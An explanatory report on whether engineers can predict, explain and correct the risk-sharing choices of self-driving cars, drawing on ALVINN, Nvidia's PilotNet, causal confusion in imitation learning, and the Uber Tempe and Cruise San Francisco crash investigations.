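# Can engineers understand the moral choices of their own self-driving cars?

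## What a moral choice in driving is, and what it takes to understand one

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake. Most of this work is routine, but routine driving often shifts risk from one person to another. Engineers build the software, but increasingly they do not write the part that makes these choices about risk. Instead, a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, learns to make them from recordings of human driving.

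Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane country road while another vehicle approaches from the opposite direction. If the car passes wide, it gives the cyclist room but moves further into the oncoming lane. A narrower pass keeps it clear of the oncoming vehicle but close to the cyclist, who may fall from the rush of air alone. To gain 40 metres on a cyclist riding at 20 km/h, the car needs about 2.9 seconds at 70 km/h and 4.8 seconds at 50 km/h. Passing more slowly is gentler on the cyclist, but the car spends longer in the oncoming lane, which raises the risk of a head-on crash. The car can also wait behind the cyclist, which delays its passenger. Each combination of gap and speed divides the risk differently among the cyclist, the people in the oncoming vehicle and the people in the car.

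Human drivers make this division all the time. In *How do oncoming traffic and cyclist lane position influence cyclist overtaking*, Rasch, Boda and colleagues (2020) had 18 drivers approach a robot cyclist from behind on a Swedish airfield while an inflatable car came the other way. When the oncoming car was about 7 seconds away, the drivers slowed and let it pass first in 23 of 33 runs, compared with 4 of 35 when it was about 10 seconds away. When the robot rode further into the lane, drivers who passed without slowing left it roughly 36 centimetres less room. The researchers concluded that the drivers were reducing the cyclist's margin to lower the risk of a head-on crash. Nobody had told the drivers whose safety to prefer. The sample is small and the cyclist was a dummy, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but earlier studies point the same way.

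A moral choice in driving is any decision that shifts risk or harm between people. The term covers both the unavoidable crash and those 36 centimetres.

### Everyday risk and the crash dilemma

The public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars began with crashes and was modeled on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the car version, the brakes fail and the software must choose whom to hit. The Moral Machine, an online survey, collected people's verdicts on such cases. In *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, a talk for a symposium on networked cars, Evans (2025) dates this phase from 2014 to 2020 and tells the audience to stop talking about the trolley problem. Engineers commonly object, as Evans also reports, that a car with a second or two left before impact should use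 that time to brake and steer to make the crash less severe, and that a well-designed car should seldom be in that situation.

Moral choices in everyday driving are harder to dismiss. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018) describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a highway with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other. It could stay in the exact centre of its lane, edge away from the truck, or edge away from the small car because its occupants are more vulnerable. All three are defensible, but a car that gives trucks more room shifts some risk to whoever is on the other side, without their consent and probably without their knowledge.

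The same post defends the crash dilemmas, arguing that choosing a lane position also involves weighing one party against another. That seems right about the ethics, but the two pose very different problems for an engineer. A true crash dilemma is so rare that a company may never record one, so nobody can check a forecast against what happens on the road. Cars pass cyclists millions of times, and engineers can measure the gaps in centimetres. A planner that leaves cyclists ten centimetres too little room will look fine on every pass and still hurt people over the life of a fleet.

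Everyday cases can be morally hard too. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) showed 18 experts a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a solid double yellow line, which forbids crossing. The opposite lane was empty and the passenger had a meeting to get to. The interviewers asked what would happen next and why, and many of the experts also said what ought to happen. Several said the car should cross the line and pass. Only one, the single expert with a legal background, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Experts cited safety on both sides, with some predicting that the car would hang back because passing is risky, and others arguing that it should pass because a slow car disrupts traffic and so adds to the risk. So even if a company sincerely promises that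 its cars put safety first, no one can tell from that promise whether a car will pass the cyclist.

What engineers know about their cars' choices also matters for assigning blame. New America argues that people may forgive a human driver who swerves into another car as a panicked reflex, while the same swerve by a self-driving car looks more like premeditated injury because it follows from the car's software, even if the software learned it. But premeditation requires someone who planned the act. If the engineers could not have foreseen the swerve and cannot explain it afterwards, the accusation fits them poorly, and it is not obvious who else should be held responsible.

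### How the software drives

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, which splits driving into stages. Cameras, radar and laser scanners collect raw data, and the car works out its own position, often against a detailed map. Perception then finds and classifies the objects around the car, such as a cyclist 40 metres ahead or an oncoming van, and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory, the sequence of positions and speeds for the car to follow. Control turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

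The planner sets the gap to the cyclist, but earlier stages can also determine the actual gap. If perception places the cyclist 30 centimetres too close to the kerb, the car will pass 30 centimetres too near, even if the planner's rule about gaps is sound.

A system with separate parts for these jobs is called modular. Its great advantage is that an engineer can find where something went wrong by looking at what one part passed to the next. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) names error propagation as a drawback, and the misplaced cyclist is an example. Nebot and Berrio Perez stress that the range of traffic situations has no practical limit, so programmers can spend years adding rules for rare events and never finish. A modular system can also include learned parts. Companies commonly train the perception part on labelled examples, and Evans's overview of AI in cars,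 which draws on a 2024 United Nations document, lists learned methods for perception and planning but none for the final actuation.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one jointly trained neural network that turns sensor data into steering, braking or a planned path. The label has broadened over the years. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many systems under this name keep internal maps of lanes, objects and free space, which engineers can inspect. These systems are still end-to-end because all their parts are trained to improve the final plan. The difference from modular systems is therefore one of degree and depends largely on which internal quantities engineers can still read. Guan and colleagues add that joint training can make it unclear which component is responsible when the model drives well, and can make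 failures harder to debug than in a modular stack.

How does a network come to leave a cyclist 1.4 metres? The main method is still imitation learning, in which training makes the network reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Inside, the network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The multipliers are its weights, commonly millions of them or more, and at the start they are close to random. Training feeds in a recorded scene, lets the network compute a trajectory, and compares this with the path the human drove. In its simplest form the error is

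L(w) = average over all scenes of | f(x, w) − y |²

where x is the sensor data, w the weights, f(x, w) the network's trajectory and y the human's. Calculus then shows, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and the training program moves each weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers it:

new w = old w − (step size) × (slope of L with respect to w)

Suppose the human driver left the cyclist 1.4 metres and the network's path leaves 1.1. The training program slightly adjusts many of the network's weights, so that in a similar scene it will leave a gap a little nearer to 1.4 metres. After millions of these adjustments, the network drives much like the people in the recordings. Nobody entered the reason the driver left 1.4 metres, because training doesn't require it. Perhaps the cyclist had wobbled, there was a pothole, or the driver was distracted.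 The trained network is a very long list of numbers, also used for merging, turning left and stopping at lights, and no line of code states a reason for the gap it leaves.

Training a network to copy human drivers can also produce choices that no human made. If two scenes give the network effectively the same input, but one driver left a gap of 1 metre and the other left 2 metres, the squared error is smallest at 1.5 metres. That average may be harmless, but if one driver waits and another overtakes, a path halfway between the two could be worse than either. Guan and colleagues warn of this averaging, and also remark that a recorded path is only what one driver did on one occasion, not the ideal path. Newer planners reduce the averaging by proposing several candidate trajectories and ranking them.

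Many developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out manoeuvres, often in simulation, and a score rewards wide safety margins, smooth driving and few human interventions. Engineers write the score, so they state what they want in general, but the trade-off the network makes in a given scene still comes from training. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect this stage to make the network drive better than humans, since imitation alone tends to copy human biases along with human skill. For example, a network that closely imitated the airfield drivers would probably leave the cyclist less room, as they did.

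### Secrecy, expertise and scale

A system is opaque when people can observe its outputs but cannot tell from its code or parameters why it produced them. In a 2016 analysis of machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its software secret. The person examining the software may lack the expertise to understand it. Or the system may be hard for anyone to understand, because learned systems, at the scale where they become useful, work in a way that does not match human reasoning.

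An injured cyclist faces all of these obstacles, and so, to a large extent, does a regulator. The company's own engineers face only the last. They have the code, the weights and the driving logs, and reading them is their job, but they can print out every weight in the planner and still not understand the 1.4 metres any better. A law that opened the files to qualified outsiders would therefore be a real gain for accountability, but those outsiders would still face the same obstacle as the engineers.

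Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the steps that matter for knowing or justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person, given the kind of creature they are, could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run too many steps too quickly for anyone to check, but the definition applies readily to neural networks. It usefully refers to a particular person and time, so the same planner can be less opaque to its builder than to a regulator, and can become less opaque once someone invents a better tool for inspecting it.

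Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition leaves open which elements count as relevant. If the process is divided into a few large steps whose results appear on the screen, people can easily know them. Nobody can know every single addition, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes to measure opacity by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why the outcomes arise. This measure is better for cars because it allows for degrees and reflects the difficulty engineers actually have. They can look up any number they like, but they have trouble understanding why the outcomes arise.

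### Predict, explain, correct

Understanding comes in degrees, so this report uses three tests to assess it: whether the engineers can predict a choice before it happens, explain it afterwards, and change it without unforeseen effects. It applies all three to each of the eight cases that follow, which range from a 1980s network that learned to steer to the 2026 models that state reasons for their manoeuvres.

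Each test can be passed in an easy way that should not count. Engineers can always "predict" a planner's output by running a copy of it on the same scene, but the car will encounter scenes they have not thought to run, and those are the ones that matter. Likewise, almost any manoeuvre can be given a plausible story, but an explanation is faithful only if it identifies what actually produced the decision. The usual check is a counterfactual test, which changes one element of the scene to see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies.

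An invented example shows how engineers can pass one test and fail another. A learned planner leaves cyclists 1.6 metres on an empty road and 1.2 metres when traffic is coming. The engineers spot the pattern in thousands of replayed scenes and can soon forecast the gap in new ones to within ten centimetres. They explain the smaller gap by the oncoming traffic. Then they erase the oncoming van from a recording and run the planner again, and the gap stays at 1.2 metres. When they keep the van and raise the car's own speed, the gap widens to 1.6 metres. The drivers in the training data had slowed down whenever traffic approached, and the network had learned to rely on the low speed and mostly ignored the van. Guan and colleagues describe this kind of shortcut, in which a model relies on the car's own state and underuses what the cameras show. The engineers' forecasts were accurate only because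 the car had always slowed for traffic, and they will fail when it meets a van without slowing, leaves the cyclist the wider gap and swings out towards the van.

With this better explanation, the engineers retrain the network on recordings chosen to break the link between speed and gap. The car now passes cyclists safely, but it has also started to swing around parked vans and over the centre line, because the same weights control both manoeuvres. The engineers could explain the planner's behaviour, but they failed to correct it without introducing another fault.

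With hand-written software, by contrast, engineers may be able to explain and change a choice that they didn't predict. They can see in the log that rule 212 set the gap, and they can quickly rewrite that rule. They didn't foresee the choice because several hundred rules interact and no one had considered that combination.

Engineers can also change a learned planner's behaviour without understanding it. They can add fallback rules, which are hand-written safety checks that overrule the planner, for example by braking hard whenever the planned gap drops below a metre. Cyclists benefit from such a rule, but the driver of a lorry close behind and the passenger in the back seat may not.

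## ALVINN and PilotNet: networks that learned to steer by watching people

The oldest of the eight cases is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a neural network for steering a van. Dean Pomerleau built it in the late 1980s as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The first version learned from simulated pictures of roads, as Pomerleau (1988) reported in *ALVINN*. It drove badly wherever the real road differed from the pictures, so Pomerleau began training it on a person's driving instead.

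The network in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* is small enough to draw on one page. Software shrinks the camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, which gives 960 numbers. Five hidden units, which sit between the input and the output, each multiply every number by a separate weight and add up the results. Thirty output units, which stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, do the same with the five hidden values. The van then steers towards the middle of the most active group of outputs. The network has 4,950 weights in all.

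Training took about five minutes. A person drove at roughly 4 miles per hour while a computer in the van paired each image with the direction the person was steering and adjusted the network's weights to reduce its steering error. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of getting back there. The software therefore shifted each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction for each shifted position. It also kept a pool of 200 scenes and mostly replaced the ones the network already handled well, so that a long straight stretch would not erase what the network had learned about bends.

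No one programmed ALVINN to detect particular road features. Its hidden units came to respond to the painted lines on a lined highway and to the road's edges on single-lane roads. Pomerleau saw this as the great advantage over hand-written systems, whose programmers had to choose the features themselves. It also meant that nobody had checked the features ALVINN learned.

### The swerve at the bridge

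Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes a network trained on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. It steered along that road for about four miles until it reached a bridge, where a concrete barrier replaced the grass median. The vehicle swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) retells the episode with a Humvee on city streets, but the thesis was written at the time and is the better source for the location.

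The cause was the grass, which appeared in the training images as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle, so its size was a good guide to how far to steer right. Pomerleau drew the network's weights as a grid of light and dark squares and found large weights in the upper corners, while the middle and bottom of the picture had little effect on the steering. A test on 180 new images supported this. The steering error more than doubled on the 32 images that showed a guardrail at the left edge of the road.

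The same network also often swerved towards or away from passing vehicles, depending on how bright they looked against the background. The swerves were small, and the safety driver did not correct them. But a car that moves towards one driver and away from another shifts risk between people, and Pomerleau never intended that to depend on something like the colour of the paint.

More training would probably not have fixed the fault. Pomerleau argues that grass is a good guide over many miles of highway, so a network lowers its total error by relying on it, even if the training includes a few bridges where this goes badly wrong. He first tried adding random speckle to the training images, a standard remedy, but the steering got worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass visible. He then succeeded by altering whole objects. In three of every four presentations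 of an image, the software recoloured, removed or added one shape, usually near the upper corners. The network's weights for those areas shrank, and it came to rely mainly on the line at the left edge of the lane. It crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles, a record at the time, before failing where the road changed width.

Pomerleau's thesis describes a tool for finding a network's weaknesses in advance. The tool moves and turns the road in the input image step by step and records how strongly each hidden unit responds. It then multiplies that response by the unit's weight to the correct steering output, which gives the unit's contribution to the right answer. In one network, two of the four hidden units seemed to work against the right answer on almost every road. Repeating the calculation for a wrong answer showed that they were suppressing wrong directions. The tool also clearly showed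 that a network trained on a road without left turns would fail on left turns, which would have been hard to tell from the weights.

But engineers can use the tool to test only the features they think to vary. Road position and heading are obvious choices, but the change from grass to concrete became one only after the vehicle had swerved. ALVINN therefore does well on explanation and poorly on prediction, with correction somewhere in between. The altered images removed one bad reason for steering, but they relied on Pomerleau's judgement that objects at the edge of the picture are unreliable for steering. Pomerleau acknowledges in his thesis that a car directly ahead can also hide the lane markings, and the altered images did little to prepare the network for that.

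### PilotNet and its score

In 2016 engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia repeated the experiment with 25 years' more computing power. They trained a network, later named PilotNet, on about 72 hours of human driving, most of it in New Jersey (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*). Of its nine layers, the first put the image into a standard form, the next five slid small filters across it to pick out patterns, and the last three combined the patterns into a steering command. The network had about 250,000 parameters, some fifty times as many as ALVINN, and it learned only from the human's steering. Because the whole network was trained together, the engineers could not say exactly which parts interpreted the image and which controlled the steering.

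They scored it with a measure they called autonomy:

autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

In simulation, an intervention happened whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the centre of its lane. The engineers assumed a person would need six seconds to take over, re-centre the car and hand back control, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90 per cent. On real roads they measured the share of time in which the car steered itself, leaving out lane changes and turns, and reported about 98 per cent for a typical local drive. At six seconds each, that would be one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of a divided highway without a takeover.

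The score is nearly useless as a measure of moral choices, because an engineer could raise it without learning how the car divides risk between people. Drifting 90 centimetres towards a cyclist does not lower the score, and drifting 110 centimetres lowers it by the same amount whether there is an oncoming lorry or an empty verge on that side.

### What the saliency map shows

The Nvidia team did want to know what the network was using. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car*, introduced a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the camera image with the most influence on the steering. Their method works on feature maps, each of which records where in the image one filter responded and how strongly:

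1. In each of the five filter layers, average all the feature maps into a single map.
2. Take the averaged map of the top layer, which is the coarsest, and enlarge it to the size of the map below.
3. Multiply the two maps point by point. The result is a mask.
4. Enlarge the mask, multiply it by the next map down, and repeat until the mask is as large as the camera image.
5. Rescale the mask to run from 0 to 1 and lay it over the image.

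Because the layers' values are multiplied, a spot stays bright only if every layer responded there. A spot with a value of 0.9 in all five layers ends at 0.59, but if one of those values is 0.1 instead, it ends at about 0.07. The top layers therefore determine which regions matter, and the lower ones add the fine outline.

The highlighted regions looked sensible. They included lane markings, the lower parts of parked cars and, in one case, a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, to the team's knowledge, had never appeared in training. To check that these regions controlled the steering, the team shifted only the highlighted pixels sideways in 200 images. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. Many explanation methods come without a counterfactual test like this one.

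The result supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. It is a median over 200 images, so it doesn't establish that the map is right for any particular decision. The experiment moved all the highlighted objects together, so it didn't show whether the lane line or the parked car mattered more. And because the method stops at the filter layers, an engineer can't tell from the map whether an object pushed the steering left or right, or how much weight the last three layers gave each object. A highlighted cyclist might mean that the car is giving the cyclist room, or that it is using the cyclist to find the edge of the road.

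One of the published saliency maps for PilotNet highlights grass at the roadside. Bojarski and colleagues present this as a sign that PilotNet uses the cues a human driver would use. ALVINN also used grass, and it swerved at the bridge, where there was none. A saliency map would have highlighted the grass in both cases, because it shows which parts of the image influence the network's steering. It doesn't show how the network will steer when those parts are missing. Motional's later concept network is meant to report human concepts instead of pixels.

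### The argument over black boxes

PilotNet became a public example of AI that nobody understands. In 2016, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, the journalist Will Knight wrote *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* for MIT Technology Review. Knight mentioned Nvidia's car as one that relied entirely on deep learning, and quoted Karl Iagnemma, founder of a robotaxi start-up, who called the output of such a system "a fairly inscrutable function". Knight argued that regulators would have to decide how to evaluate these systems, and that carmakers already knew this might be difficult. When he wrote about Nvidia's car again in 2017, he found it impressive and a bit unsettling that no engineer had written the instructions it followed and that it wasn't completely clear how it made its decisions.

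In Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, also from 2017, the robot ethicist Alan Winfield puts the objection in legal terms. He says that after a serious accident, it is unacceptable to tell a judge that nobody understands why the car did what it did. The usual reply is that people are opaque too. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi told the magazine that people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. That is true, but the reply is weaker for cars because a company installs the same network in every car it sells, so a flaw in it spreads further than one driver's bad habit.

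Nvidia's engineers largely accepted the description but disputed how much it mattered. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) write that large networks are too complex for humans to comprehend, and that high performance inevitably means giving up fine-grained explainability. They give the example of a snow-covered road in New Jersey that PilotNet drove on, and doubt that anyone could write adequate rules for driving there.

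"We may never know why" is too strong, at least for engineers who have the car and time to experiment. Pomerleau did find out why the car swerved, but only afterward, and he had full access to the network and a safety driver's account of what had happened. An accident investigator may have only a single recording.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Since the recordings leave out the driver's reasons, the network may learn to rely on any other feature that predicts the driver's actions equally well. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give an example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). The camera's view includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. This kind of error is called causal confusion.

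An invented example shows why training would produce a network that relies on the light. Suppose ten minutes of driving are recorded at ten frames a second, which gives 6,000 frames. The driver brakes 20 times for three seconds each, and the light follows the pedal with a delay of one frame. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. It makes 40 errors and scores 99.3 per cent. Another network brakes when it detects a hazard ahead, which is the right reason, but hazards are hard to see and it is wrong in three frames in a hundred. It scores 97 per cent, so training selects the network that relies on the light. Testing both networks on new recordings of human driving will give the same ranking.

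On the road, the car never brakes, because it brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if the car brakes.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the same example in terms of a hidden common cause. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, so the light and the braking occur together in the recordings. One occurs without the other only when something other than the human is driving.

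Covering the dashboard would fix this example. But earlier camera frames and the car's current speed also reveal what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing it. De Haan and colleagues therefore look for cases where giving the network more information makes it drive worse. They found the same problem in the computer game Pong, where a network that could see its previous move predicted recorded play better but played worse. They also reprint driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in a realistic video game. The network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better, but it needed 2.94 interventions on average, against 1.30 for the network without it, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts vary too widely to prove much alone, though the network without the recent path also did better on interventions and distance driven.

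They propose experimenting, because recordings alone generally cannot show which inputs matter. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it can act on any hypothesis about which ones matter. Ten inputs give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, hypotheses. They then let the network act on various hypotheses and score the results, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the hypotheses lead to the most different actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that the demonstrations used simplified environments into which the researchers had put the misleading clue themselves, and that the method requires the learner to try things out. For a car, that means letting a network drive, at least in simulation, when it may have learned the wrong reasons to brake.

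### Networks with equal scores

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a related problem they called underspecification. The same training procedure can produce many networks that score equally well on test data but behave differently in new situations. They trained models repeatedly, changing little more than the random starting numbers, in fields that included image recognition and medicine. The models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on unusual ones. Unlike in causal confusion, where the worse driver may get the better score, the scores here are equal, so the company has no reason to prefer either network and may ship the wrong one by chance. On Pomerleau's two miles of highway, a network that followed the grass could have scored the same as one that followed the lane line.

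Nvidia ran into a version of this in 2019. To test new networks, the team used a simulator that warped real video to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position. Simulator scores kept rising, but then driving on real roads became less stable. The team got a clue when networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator, on recordings in which the human driver had changed lanes. Bojarski and colleagues worked out that the warping left traces in the image, such as distorted lampposts, which the networks used to follow the original driver's path. Some traces were too subtle for a person to see.

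Pomerleau had met almost the same fault decades earlier. When ALVINN's software shifted an image sideways, it at first filled the missing strip at the edge by smearing the road's painted line. Pomerleau explains in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that the length of the smear indicated the correct steering direction, and the network learned to use it. A more realistic way of filling the gap cut the steering error on real images by 37 per cent.

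Nvidia's team designed a test for whether a network was just copying the human driver's position in the lane. They drove the same highway twice, once close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right, and ran each network on both recordings. A network that wasn't copying should take the same position in the lane both times. If the human was a metre off centre on each run and the network drifted half a metre the same way, it scored 50 per cent, and many networks scored higher. The team then trained the networks on the centre of the lane, marked by hand, instead of the human's path. Scores fell below 5 per cent and the cars drove well on the road.

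PilotNet's engineers did about as well on the three tests as Pomerleau did. They could explain the cheating and check the explanation with an experiment, but the road results shocked them. They also failed to predict a problem at a 2017 trade show in Las Vegas, where they had trained the car on the demonstration course. Before the opening, someone changed the fencing and banners around the track, and the car no longer stayed in its lane. The engineers retrained it on the spot, and it drove well for the rest of the show. They could correct PilotNet quickly once they had seen a failure, but each correction required more training, and they could discover its side effects only by driving the car more. They also found that even a few wrongly labelled recordings could cause unexpected failures.

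### The same faults in newer networks

Current end-to-end models are vastly larger than ALVINN and PilotNet, but the faults remain. In 2026, Guan and colleagues warned about planners that rely on the car's own state, a problem closely related to the brake-light example. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a robotics paper from November 2026, calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Its examples include networks that repeat their previous action, and driving networks that receive the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Some researchers instead blame the network's own small errors, which carry it into situations the recordings never covered. The paper finds that, under either explanation, each case has needed its own fix, apart from the general but laborious remedy of repeatedly asking an expert. In the robot set-up it analyses,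 copying an input solves the training problem exactly, so no amount of extra data removes the shortcut. Pomerleau made a similar argument about the grass, although the grass, unlike the robot's input, was sometimes missing.

Researchers have made a little progress in explaining these networks, though Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, still call interpreting them a major challenge. They change how the network is trained, rather than inspecting it afterwards. They add a term to the training error that rewards the network when its feature maps respond to different parts of the image, which makes it easier to see which regions contributed to a command. Their model also committed fewer traffic offences in a driving simulator. This is encouraging because Nvidia's engineers had assumed that explainability must reduce performance,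 but the result comes from simulation, where PilotNet's networks had learned to cheat.

Like the old maps, the new ones cannot show the influence of anything outside the camera image. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's network, for example, also receives the car's speed as a separate number. If the network keeps the car stopped at a green light because the speed is zero, a map of the image cannot show that reason.

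## Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco: crashes that engineers could reconstruct

Engineers had to study weights and alter pictures to learn what ALVINN and PilotNet relied on. The software in the cars that Uber tested in 2018 and Cruise ran in 2023 was split into modules, and the cars stored much of each module's output. After each company's worst crash, investigators could use these records to trace the software's decisions to within a fraction of a second.

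On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software registered.

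### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". Each label usually came with a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software used this goal and the object's past positions to predict where it would go. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its past positions.

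| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
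| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road all this time, at a pace of five or six feet a second, as the lane widths in the NTSB's report suggest. A straight line through her positions at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact puts her in the car's lane at about the moment of impact. The sensors had supplied the measurements needed for that forecast, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her.

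The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The right label might not have helped much, because the designers had not planned for people who cross outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software assigned such people no goal. It could predict their crossing only from their observed speed, and only while it kept labelling them pedestrians.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far into the lane for the car to steer around her, and the software registered an emergency.

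### One second without braking

Uber's engineers had written an emergency rule they called action suppression. For one second, the software held back any braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not warn the operator that the delay had begun.

An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash once the second was over, the car braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before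 impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms. The software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for them would endanger the car's occupants and people in the vehicles behind. That concern was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, although the NTSB does not say how many of those collisions followed sudden braking.

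The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Braking at once is the better policy if

p × H > (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance that an alarm is real, H is the harm that immediate braking prevents when it is real, and F is the average harm done by a needless emergency stop. If one alarm in a hundred is real, immediate braking is better only if H is more than 99 times F. The person in front of the car bears H, while F falls on the people inside it and behind it. Uber's engineers may never have written down anything like this, but any length of delay implies an answer. Some planners carry explicit ethical weights for such trade-offs. Uber's was a setting in seconds, and it favoured the people in and behind the car on the assumption that the operator would protect everyone else.

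The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered at least as much as the delay, which accounts of the crash usually concentrate on. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, ignoring any lag in the brakes, suggests that the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph without the delay. With no delay and the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed at which most pedestrians survive.

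The Volvo also came from the factory with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's software switched this system off whenever the software took control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

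Uber made its corrections within nine months of the crash. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, braked without delay, and braked hard even when it could only make a crash less severe. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. When the company replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version, the software identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it dropped the delay, which suggests that the delay had done little to prevent them. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where false alarms are easier to avoid and do less harm.

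### How the Cruise car came to drag a woman

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had its worst crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. It hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause, and released a redacted copy of Exponent's review and a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024).

A woman crossing a street against the signal walked in front of the Cruise car, which had no one in it, and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

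The manoeuvre came from a rule about how to stop after a collision. The response depended partly on where the car had been hit, which the software estimated from the last tracked position of whatever the car had struck. The woman was so low and so close to the bumper that the laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The rule for this side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane and stop there, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

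The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong rule should have kept it still. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software calculated that the car had further to go. The car stopped after 20 feet only because the woman's body was holding back a rear wheel, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction.

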